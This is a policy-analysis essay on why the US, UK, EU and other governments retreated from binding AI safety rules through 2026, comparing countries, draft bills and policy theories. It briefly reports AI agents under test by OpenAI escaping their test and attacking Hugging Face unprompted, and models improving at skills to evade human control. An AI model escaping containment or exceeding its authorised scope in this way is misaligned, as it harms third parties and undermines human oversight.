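In Britain, members of Parliament were still discussing the danger after ministers had stopped emphasising it. The House of Commons debated AI safety in December 2025, under a procedure that did not allow a vote (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A month later Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). He thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for helping with his speech. ControlAI also drafted a bill to prevent the development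 of superintelligence. A Labour MP introduced it, but bills of this kind very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). Some of this attention came from organised lobbying, though there were politicians willing to help.

Whittlestone thinks policymakers' interest has "waxed and waned dramatically", and her best example is the change from an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to an AI Action Summit in Paris. The change is good evidence that governments turned away from AI safety, but it is weak evidence of why they did. If a summit's name measures both governments' attention and their policy, lower attention can't explain the change in policy.

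### Why quiet years prove little

Three years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against a theory that expects one from later, more capable systems. Suppose someone gives such a theory a probability p, and q is the chance of three quiet years if the theory is true. If the theory is false, no catastrophe will happen. By Bayes' rule, the probability after three quiet years should be

p × q ÷ (p × q + 1 − p)

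Let p, the initial probability that the theory is true, be 10%. If the theory puts the danger from early systems at 0.1% a year, then q, the probability it gives to three years without a catastrophe, is about 99.7%, and the probability that the theory is true barely changes, from 10% to 9.97%. If the theory had predicted a 20% chance of catastrophe every year from 2023, q would be only 51.2%, and the probability that the theory is true should drop to about 5.4%. Most of the warnings of 2023 were closer to the first case.

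Someone who always places the danger a few years away can't be proved wrong, so evidence that arrives before any catastrophe is useful. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that this evidence counts against the risk. Believers in a rapid take-off sometimes say that AI is not yet capable enough for one, but the paper responds that AI performance has improved smoothly as developers added computing power and data, across more than six orders of magnitude, with no sign of a sudden change.

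This is a reasonable argument against a sudden take-off but a weaker one against other dangers. A model that steadily gets better at finding software flaws threatens a particular bank only once it can find a flaw the bank has missed. The House of Lords Library cites a December 2025 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that models were improving at some of the skills they would need to evade human control. Experts still disagreed about when, if ever, loss of control would become a significant risk.

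Years without a catastrophe affect political support for AI safety more than they should affect estimates of the risk. If a government requires safety tests and no disaster follows, voters can't tell whether the tests worked or were unnecessary, while the companies that pay for them notice the cost immediately. A minister has little to gain from preventing something that experts expect after the next election. David Sacks could also use the lack of a take-off to argue that the "doomer" predictions had failed.

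Limited attention and resources keep many problems off governments' agendas (Signé, 2026, *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*). In 2024 the Democratic congressman Don Beyer argued against ignoring unlikely disasters. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that he said of the possible end of humanity, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that", and pointed out that hurricanes happen all the time.

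### The warnings and incidents of 2026

Attention returned in stages, beginning in April 2026 with Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model. Officials could easily imagine criminals or foreign spies using a similar model to break into the software of banks or power grids, even though Mythos had not caused a disaster.

The export controls that the Commerce Department briefly imposed on Anthropic in June were the closest the federal government came that year to a binding safety measure on a frontier developer. But export controls mainly determine who can get a technology and set no standard for testing it. The department can also lift them a month later without leaving a rule for other companies.

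The most serious incident came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without anyone telling them to. Earlier warnings about loss of control had relied mostly on forecasts and laboratory experiments.

In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. Their companies would lose money from a slowdown, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss as insincere. They also had good reason to want a slowdown that applied to everyone, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals.

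The calls for binding rules came from a wider group than the donors and researchers who had dominated the debate in 2023. On 16 September a coalition told the Senate in a letter that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies as well as established AI safety groups (ARI, 2026). They wanted mandatory standards and independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

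### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump chose voluntary measures. On 29 September he met technology executives at the White House, where they signed an accord that relies on outside safety audits and stronger internal controls. The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* quotes him as saying at the meeting, "We have a very big lead, and we're going to keep our lead". Audits could reveal problems that a company has missed or hidden, but no company has a legal duty to keep the promises it made in the accord.

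Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force he presented as following from the accord, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include JD Vance, Pete Hegseth and Scott Bessent. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists Sacks as a member. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

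The charter leaves little room for new duties on companies. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials intend industry to remain the main manager of risk. The members will review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend improvements to the federal response "under existing authorities". Their work could still help, since better reporting would let officials notice an attack sooner. The charter also allows an extension, or for a government agency to take over the work.

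Clayton had already rejected a pause in a television interview on 30 September. He said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it had done with aviation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The comparison supports binding rules better than it supports his position, because American law bars airlines from carrying passengers in aircraft that regulators have not certified. So does his other example, investor protection at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to run, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their finances.

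"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal. He thought leading in AI would help America deal with its dangers, much as Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan had argued. Bessent was more dismissive. In the spring he had reportedly wanted stronger protections against models like Mythos, but by October he was calling industry leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist and unhelpful, The Business Times reported. He may still have worried about cyberattacks while doubting the existential risk.

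### Draft bills in Congress

Congress considered stronger measures than the White House did. In mid-September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies. Under it, the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

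Anthropic gave members of Congress its own draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). House Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders also made proposals, and Landes describes Sanders's plan in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports on changes to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that originally had authors from both parties.

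| Proposal | What it would do | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Senate negotiators' draft | Create a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | Stan |
| Anthropic's draft | Require tests, safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews, and override some state laws | Baker Botts |
| FRONTIER Act, as Representative Lori Trahan is revising it | Expand incident reporting, require audits of AI that helps build new AI, and override only weaker state laws | Lau and colleagues |
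| Bills by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Pause training runs above 10^25 operations until a federal review system is working | Landes |

The proposals set very different conditions for stopping a model. Sanders and Casar would halt work above a fixed amount of computing power, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's reporting rule, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model could foreseeably, and soon, cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading companies had disclosed caused widespread deaths or that much damage, but a judge could act on a risk before any harm occurred.

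None of these proposals had become law by 1 December 2026. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes, and the Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee. The Democratic majorities that won in November do not take over until January. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democratic senators, who would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, and notes that Democrats also disagree about licensing and liability.

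Some members of Congress were preparing for lasting attention to AI safety. In November, representatives from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Beyer as one of its leaders. Its members plan to help write bills and to investigate AI malfunctions quickly.

Congress moved faster on data centres, whose costs voters could already see. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from some of those costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also change the federal permitting process, so senators had other reasons to support it. Still, Downs's theory would predict roughly this pattern, because people with high electricity bills can keep complaining after news coverage fades.

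Other issues were also competing for attention again. In November a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset led members of both parties to demand tighter limits on chip sales. They hoped to add these to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass.

### Attention without binding rules

Legislation is slow, so the lack of a new law by December 2026 does not prove that attention made no difference. Biden's record is a better comparison because he acted without waiting for Congress. Five months after the extinction statement of May 2023, he used the Defense Production Act to require safety reports from developers. By December 2026, almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump had responded with an accord and a task force, although he had the same law available and much stronger evidence of danger.

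More attention led to more government activity in 2026, but it did not determine whether the measures would be binding. Trump would probably not have signed an order on reviewing new models without the alarm over Mythos, and the September accord is hard to imagine without the summer's incidents. But he refused binding rules both in January 2025, when few people were pressing him on AI safety, and in September 2026, when most voters and the leaders of several of the largest AI companies wanted more caution.

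Fading attention is a weak explanation for why Trump dropped the reporting rule, though it may have reduced the political risk by ensuring that few voters noticed. It better explains why governments that had promised new rules, such as Britain's, could keep postponing them.

The choice of voluntary measures will matter more if attention fades again. A law stays in force until somebody repeals it, and the testing bodies of 2023 survived in part because they had staff and budgets. The White House accord depends on companies keeping their promises, and the Super Intelligence Force may finish its work in February.

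## What a comparison of countries shows

In 2025, Labour parties governed Britain and Australia, Liberals governed Canada, and France had a centrist president. By the end of the year, all four governments had moved away from binding AI rules, as the Republicans had in Washington. American party politics therefore can't be the whole cause of the turn. It could still be the original cause if the other governments moved only after Trump took office and because they feared his reaction.

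Dates help to separate these possibilities. A government that turned away from AI safety before January 2025 can't have been responding to Trump's policies, so an early turn is strong evidence of domestic causes. A later turn is only weak evidence of American influence, because the government might have done the same for its own reasons under a different American president.

### Nine governments compared

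The table dates each turn from the first time a government publicly opposed, dropped or postponed AI rules that it had supported or inherited. Growth and export figures are for 2024, and growth is rounded. The share of goods exports sold to the United States is a rough measure of how much American tariffs could hurt an economy.

| Government | In office at the time | First clear turn | Growth | Home AI developers | Exports to the US | What changed in law |
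|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans | January 2025 | 3% | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others | – | Ended mandatory safety reports |
| United Kingdom | Labour | February 2025 | 1% | Google DeepMind, American-owned | About 16% | Nothing, but a promised bill slipped |
| European Union | Commission under a centre-right president | February 2025 | 1% | Mistral | About 21% | Liability proposal withdrawn, some AI Act duties delayed |
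| France | Centrists | November 2023 | 1% | Mistral | About 8% | Helped to weaken the AI Act before it passed |
| Canada | Liberals | June 2025 | 2% | Cohere | About 76% | AI bill lapsed |
| Australia | Labor | December 2025 | 1% | No frontier developer | About 5% | Planned mandatory guardrails dropped |
| Japan | Liberal Democrats (conservative) | None | 0% | Sakana AI, Preferred Networks | About 20% | New law without penalties |
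| South Korea | Conservative president, opposition-run legislature | None | 2% | Naver, LG | About 19% | New law with some safety duties |
| India | Bharatiya Janata Party (right-wing) | March 2024 | 6–7% | Sarvam AI | About 18% | Permission requirement dropped |

No single factor predicts which governments turned away from AI safety. Parties of the left, centre and right all did. India's economy was growing quickly and Japan's hardly at all, yet neither country has binding rules for frontier models. Australia had no frontier developer to protect and sold little to the United States, but it dropped its plans to regulate AI. South Korea was far more exposed to tariffs and still passed an AI law.

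### France and Mistral

France is the best case for separating the influence of domestic industry from that of the United States, because Emmanuel Macron was the French president before and after the country changed its position, and Joe Biden was the US president throughout. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's planned AI Act to general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Kraus notes that about 18 months later, France was opposing the rules it had asked for.

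After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Arthur Mensch co-founded the French AI company Mistral. It was four weeks old and had no products when it raised $113 million in June 2023, according to Vanham (2023). That week, Mensch shared a stage in Paris with Macron, who promised to "invest like crazy" in AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how easily Mistral reached officials. The company had 22 employees, but it met the head of the European Commission's digital department little more than two months after its founding. Macron also invited it to dinner. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been Macron's digital minister. While in office, O told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation". By 2023 he was warning that the AI Act could kill Mistral, in which he reportedly held shares.

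Mensch argued that governments should regulate what people do with a model rather than the model itself. In a statement quoted by Willison (2023) on 16 November, he compared models to the programming language C, which nobody regulates even though criminals can write malware in it. The comparison is weak for the most dangerous uses, because someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how, whereas a capable model may supply the knowledge its user lacks.

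The next day, Macron asked for a law that would "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). He may not have got the idea from Mensch, since other companies were making the same argument. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had made it in papers for the German government, and met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November.

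France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint paper in which they supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for general-purpose models (Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). Their governments were centrist, centre-left and right-wing respectively, so a shared ideology can't explain the agreement. The interests of domestic AI companies can't fully explain it either, because Italy had no developer as prominent as France's Mistral or Germany's Aleph Alpha.

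They got part of what they wanted. In December 2023 negotiators removed most of the duties that the European Parliament had proposed for general-purpose models, but kept transparency rules for all of them and stricter duties for those trained with the most computing power. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the startups "captured" the process. Macron still called the result "not a good idea" and complained that Europe would regulate things "that we no longer produce or invent", according to Brussels Signal (2023). But Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable".

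Macron had courted startups since 2017, before Mistral existed, but Mistral gave him a French company that the rules might hurt, which he had not had in 2022. ChatGPT's success also made European leaders afraid of falling behind. Neither cause had anything to do with Trump, and they came too close together to separate their effects.

### The European Union's withdrawn directive and delayed duties

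The AI liability directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Courts could have ordered companies to release technical documents and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise. The Commission was still promoting the directive in July 2024, when it sent lawmakers an updated version that gave more responsibility to companies using AI (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*).

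Seven months later, on 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Vance gave his speech in Paris the same day. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision but that the directive's prospects were already poor. Earlier American complaints could have caused the withdrawal, but the speech can hardly have done so, because the decision was part of a work programme for the whole Commission, which takes much longer than a day to write.

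The official reason for withdrawing the proposal was "no foreseeable agreement". The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025) gives the same reason for 22 of its 37 withdrawals, and 16 of those 22 proposals dated from 2018 or earlier. The Commission waited much longer before abandoning most of its other blocked proposals, which suggests that it no longer wanted this one very much.

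Opinion on the withdrawal did not follow party lines. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member of the European Parliament, said it would create "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech" (SCL's *European Commission issues work programme for 2025*).

The second European retreat was from the AI Act itself. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said this was "not about backing down from the rules" but about having technical standards ready first (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*).

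| AI Act duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models: documentation, and risk management for the largest | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine developers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI built into products such as lifts and toys | August 2027 | August 2028 |
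| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | None | December 2026 |

Virkkunen's explanation is plausible. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the original deadline was practically impossible to meet (The Decoder, *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it*). The final law also sets fixed dates, so late standards will not automatically bring another delay (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Raposo, who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly bought itself time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

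The Omnibus was hardly a retreat on frontier AI. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged and gave the Commission's AI Office new powers to investigate and inspect companies. The delay to the high-risk duties fits worries about European growth much better than a wish mainly to please Washington. Those duties also burden thousands of European businesses, while the duties for the largest models fall mostly on American developers.

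### Canada and Australia

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. It was still in committee when Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025, and it lapsed along with all other unfinished bills. This happened two weeks before Trump's inauguration, and the immediate cause was Trudeau's political collapse.

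Canada changed course when the next government chose not to revive the bill. Mark Carney, also a Liberal, won the April election and appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June Solomon said that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". He also argued that it was hard for Canada to impose constraints that the United States and China did not want. That argument involves American influence, but it is about competition and would hold without any threat from Trump. Canada kept the AI safety institute it had opened in November 2024.

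Australia changed course more slowly. In September 2024 the Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing and human oversight, for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. Labor won re-election in May 2025, but Ed Husic, the minister behind the plan, lost his cabinet post when his own Right faction withdrew its support as the party shared out ministries. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails and estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years. The National AI Plan of 2 December left the guardrails out and relied on existing laws.

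A week before publishing their AI plan, Australian ministers announced an AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding, so they had not lost interest in AI's dangers. They also did not seem especially afraid of American technology companies, because eight days after publishing the plan they began to enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which those companies had fought. The better explanation is that they expected AI rules to slow economic growth, and that no visible harm had led the public to demand such rules as it had demanded the social media ban.

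### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan had mostly relied on voluntary guidance for AI, so it had few binding rules to weaken. Its AI law of May 2025 requires the government to promote research and adoption and lets it investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but it sets no fines.

South Korea moved in the other direction. In December 2024, amid a political crisis and just after impeaching the conservative president, the National Assembly passed an AI law with support from both main parties. The law requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. Kraus quotes commentators who found it "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's, and the maximum fine is only about $20,000. The law took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. South Korea shows that a country with ambitious AI companies could add safety duties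 while other governments were turning away from AI safety, as long as those duties cost companies little.

On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told large platforms to get government permission before offering untested AI models to the public. It dropped the requirement on 15 March, after startup founders and investors objected. India later decided against a separate AI law for the time being. Like France, India changed course while Biden was president and after its own technology industry complained.

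Other developing countries had never made safety the priority. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) studied national AI strategies from thirteen African countries. All thirteen strongly emphasised development, but their attention to safety ranged from low to high and mostly concerned problems such as disinformation and data privacy. This shows that governments can put growth first without American pressure or frontier companies of their own, but it does not explain why richer countries changed.

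### American trade pressure

Trump put pressure on other countries over their technology rules. In February 2025 he threatened tariffs in response to foreign measures, such as digital services taxes, that he thought discriminated against American companies. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, gave more space to digital trade barriers in his annual report than his predecessor had. According to Kraus, the administration also lobbied against efforts to implement the AI Act. In December 2025 Greer's office warned that European service companies could face restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules, and named Mistral as one of them.

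Canada's cancellation of its digital services tax is a publicly documented example of successful US pressure. Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, and Carney's government cancelled it two days later, hours before the first payments were due.

No case involving AI safety rules is equally clear. Britain comes closest, because unnamed sources said ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to align with Trump. For the EU, Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash, industry pressure and the desire for growth, but does not rank them. South Korea promised Washington in November 2025 that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies, but still brought its AI law into force two months later.

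A government may also give way before anyone threatens it, which would leave no public trace. But if fear of tariffs were the main cause, the countries most exposed to them should have retreated furthest. Neither Australia's decision nor South Korea's fits this pattern.

### Frontier laws in American states

American states allow a cleaner comparison than countries do, because they share a president, a national economy and foreign rivals. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and Democrats control the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three.

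Some Republican states also regulated AI, but mostly for other reasons. Kraus mentions the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which bans, for example, building AI intended to encourage self-harm or crime, and a Utah law that protects people who confide in mental health chatbots. Neither law requires developers to prepare for a catastrophe.

A Republican legislator in Utah proposed a bill on frontier safety plans, and in February 2026 the White House told the state's leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to it. The four Republican bills counted by the German Marshall Fund also suggest that Republican legislators were willing to propose such rules. But Trump's opposition was a bigger political problem for them than for Democrats, so party had more influence on which bills became law than on who wanted them.

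Party affiliation did not always determine a politician's position on AI regulation. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a major AI law in 2024 and a year later supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

California is also evidence against the idea that governments avoid regulating companies they depend on. It has more leading AI companies than any other state and was the first to pass a frontier AI law. But Governor Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, so the state's dependence on the industry may have determined how much the law required of companies.

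### Speeches in 33 parliaments

A government's position may also depend on being in office. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used keywords to find 19,411 speeches that might concern AI, and then a language model to identify the 5,317 about AI and work. They also used the model to sort these by whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity and by what the speaker wanted done. The model's classification of whether a speech concerned AI and work matched a human coder's in 97.8% of the 538 cases in the main check.

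Support for adoption and investment made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers proposed, followed by regulation or restriction (21.8%), training (20.6%) and compensation for workers (2.3%). Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, while about nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described it as a threat. Social democrats were evenly divided but leaned towards adoption, which fits the behaviour of Labour governments in Britain and Australia.

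Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and favour investment, and less likely to favour regulation. The gap remained after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for country, year and party family, though they consider it secondary to the differences between party families. Ministers have to answer for growth and public services, which may explain the gap.

The study shows only an association. Parties that win elections may already have been more optimistic about AI than similar parties that lose. A better test would follow the same party from opposition into government. Labour in Britain, for example, promised binding rules in its manifesto and then delayed them in office. The speeches are also about jobs and workplaces, and someone who welcomes AI at work may still fear its use in a biological attack. Even the calls for regulation were most often about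 copyright and creative work.

### Why nine countries are not nine tests

Comparisons like these have a weakness called Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889. If countries copy one another, similar behaviour in ten of them may count as only one confirmation of a theory rather than ten.

A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If n countries have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

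n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent countries. Nine countries with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8. Nobody has measured the real correlation for AI policy, but it can't be close to zero. These governments attended the same summits, heard from the same companies and feared losing the same investment. France is also part of the European Union, so the table partly counts it twice.

Australia shows how one country's AI policy can influence another's. Its 2024 proposals drew on the EU's AI Act and Canada's bill. By the time it published its plan in December 2025, Canada's bill had lapsed, and less than two weeks earlier the European Commission had proposed delaying the EU's rules. If Australian ministers had gone ahead with the 2024 proposals, they would have been adopting rules like those Canada had abandoned and the EU was seeking to postpone. Chatham House finds that many other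 governments that might have followed the EU's example are also turning away from strict regulation or seeking closer ties with Washington or Beijing.

This weakness affects the early cases less. When France and India turned away from AI safety, they had no large retreat to copy, and neither could have been obeying Trump.

### What remains for party, structure and American influence

These cases are too few and too closely connected to measure how much each cause contributed, but they do limit what each can explain. Party politics explains the American case best. The United States was the only one of the nine where a new party took office and abolished a safety duty for frontier models that was already in force. Party politics also helps explain which American states passed frontier laws. It explains very little of what happened in Britain, Canada and Australia, where the party that had promised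 AI rules also postponed or dropped them.

American influence could explain at most four of the six turns away from AI safety outside the United States: those of Britain, the EU, Canada and Australia. Even there, it probably affected the timing and how confidently ministers spoke more than the direction of policy. Once the largest AI power had rejected new rules, a smaller country that adopted them alone risked losing investment and could do little to make American models safer.

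Structural causes explain the largest share of the turn away from AI safety: the need for growth, the wish to have AI companies at home and dependence on foreign ones. These pressures were present in all six countries or blocs and had already changed policy in two of them before Trump returned to office. They are a much better explanation for governments resisting costly rules than for governments abandoning cheap ones. South Korea and California faced the same pressures and still passed modest safety laws, while Trump revoked a reporting requirement that had cost companies very little.

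## How theories of policy change account for the turn

The need for growth and the rivalry with China both existed well before January 2025, yet Trump ended the main federal safety requirement in a single day. In 2026, when the evidence of danger was much stronger than in 2023, he responded mainly with voluntary measures. Political scientists have long studied why strong pressures can have no effect for years and then lead to a sudden decision, and their best-known theories differ on what must happen before the decision comes.

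### Multiple streams

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* divides policymaking into three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as theirs to fix, often after a dramatic "focusing event". In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the public mood. Governments can act when the streams meet in a brief "policy window", but someone usually has to bring them together. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and Mintrom (2019) quotes his view that their defining trait is a "willingness to invest their resources" in the hope of a later return.

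Proposals may have to exist before anyone in power wants them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often moves to another problem before officials can work out options from scratch, so most policy windows close without major change.

The theory fits January 2025 well. The election changed the politics, and a proposal was ready because Trump had promised to cancel Biden's order, but the problem came last. Nikolaos Zahariadis, quoted by Hudson, explains that policymakers sometimes start with a pet policy and then look for a problem to attach it to, especially when a political change gave them the chance to act. David Sacks did this after the revocation, when he used DeepSeek's R1 model to justify it.

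In 2023, by contrast, American officials started with a problem, raised by ChatGPT and the warnings of extinction, and looked for a tool until they found the Defense Production Act. Britain had a window in July 2024, when Labour, which had promised binding rules, won a large majority. But its ministers introduced no bill, and within a year they had other priorities.

Explaining 2026 requires a later refinement of the theory. Signé describes how Nicole Herweg and her colleagues split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, which determines whether anyone adopts it. Vetoes and party numbers matter mostly in the second. Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face opened the agenda window wide, and Congress had several draft bills to choose from. The decision window stayed nearly shut because the president opposed binding rules, so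 only voluntary measures got through, such as the June order on reviewing new models.

In August 2025, some people in Washington expected a window for legislation. Kauffman's *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears* quotes an experienced adviser who said that month, "Stars are aligning with who is in control of the government." By December 2026, Congress had still passed no frontier AI law.

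An obvious objection to the theory is that nothing could prove it wrong. An analyst can explain any decision by finding that the three streams met, and any failure by finding that one was missing. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) applied the theory to the AI strategies of six Gulf monarchies. It found all three streams aligned in the United Arab Emirates but only the problem and policy streams joined in Saudi Arabia, and it is hard to see what result would have counted against the theory.

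Cairney and Zahariadis listed conditions that researchers can check in advance. According to Signé, they expect the politics stream to favour a proposal when the governing party "owns" the issue, the proposal suits the national mood, and organised opposition is weak. In September 2026 binding AI rules suited the national mood, but Republicans did not own the issue and well-funded investors opposed the rules. Someone checking these conditions could have predicted Trump's refusal.

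### Who can join the streams

Kingdon's claim that the streams are independent is also doubtful when the same companies supply the technology, the experts and the campaign money. If each stream were independently favourable in 30% of months, all three would be favourable together in 2.7% of months. A company that could make two of them always coincide would raise this to 9%.

*Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2025) argues that large technology companies influence every stream, and that ChatGPT's release was a focusing event that gave them more power. The event that alarmed safety researchers may therefore also have strengthened the companies they wanted to regulate. *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) presents this combination of roles as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real companies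 match only partly. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws illustrates how partial the match can be.

The public can also influence the agenda, but apparently not on every aspect of AI. Using text analysis and time series, *Is technology governance changing* found that public attention predicted policymakers' attention to AI in general and to its role in economic innovation, but not to its social and ethical implications. The study's categories may not capture catastrophic risk well, but if the same pattern holds there, public alarm in 2026 was likely to move Congress faster on electricity costs than on dangerous models.

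Uncertainty is a further difficulty for Kingdon's framework, which is about ambiguity. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define ambiguity as having more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Hemesath (2025), in *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, objects that this leaves out cases where policymakers don't know enough. Loss of control is such a case, because two officials can define the danger identically and still have no agreed way to estimate how likely it is.

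### Punctuated equilibrium

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policies barely change from year to year, while a few change enormously. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) attributes this to limited attention, much as Anthony Downs did in his issue-attention cycle. Presidents and legislatures can deal with only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to specialists.

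If a single interest dominates the specialists, it has a policy monopoly, which relies on a simple and attractive image of the issue. Critics get little attention, and policy stays much the same. A new image can attract outsiders, who take the issue to another venue, such as Congress, the courts or a state government. Each change of image or venue then makes the next one easier. American nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with progress and expertise, and the monopoly began to collapse when opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage.

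Under the theory, policy can change very fast when several kinds of attention rise together. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings about crime all peaked at about the same time. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972.

The image of AI policy has changed more than once. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived threat to humanity. By August 2025, R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) described an "AI vibe shift" in which the race with China had become the dominant concern in Congress. R Street is a free-market think tank that favours light regulation, but its account matches what lawmakers were saying in public. The venue also changed, from technical staff at NIST to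 a party platform and then the White House.

AI safety had no equilibrium to upset, because nobody held a monopoly on safety policy that a new image of the issue could break. The reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months, and the American institute was barely a year old when Trump took office. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* examined 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and described the AI agenda as still "being established". Jacobson and colleagues found that in 2019–2022 AI had no policy community of its own, no settled coalitions and no clear definition of the problem.

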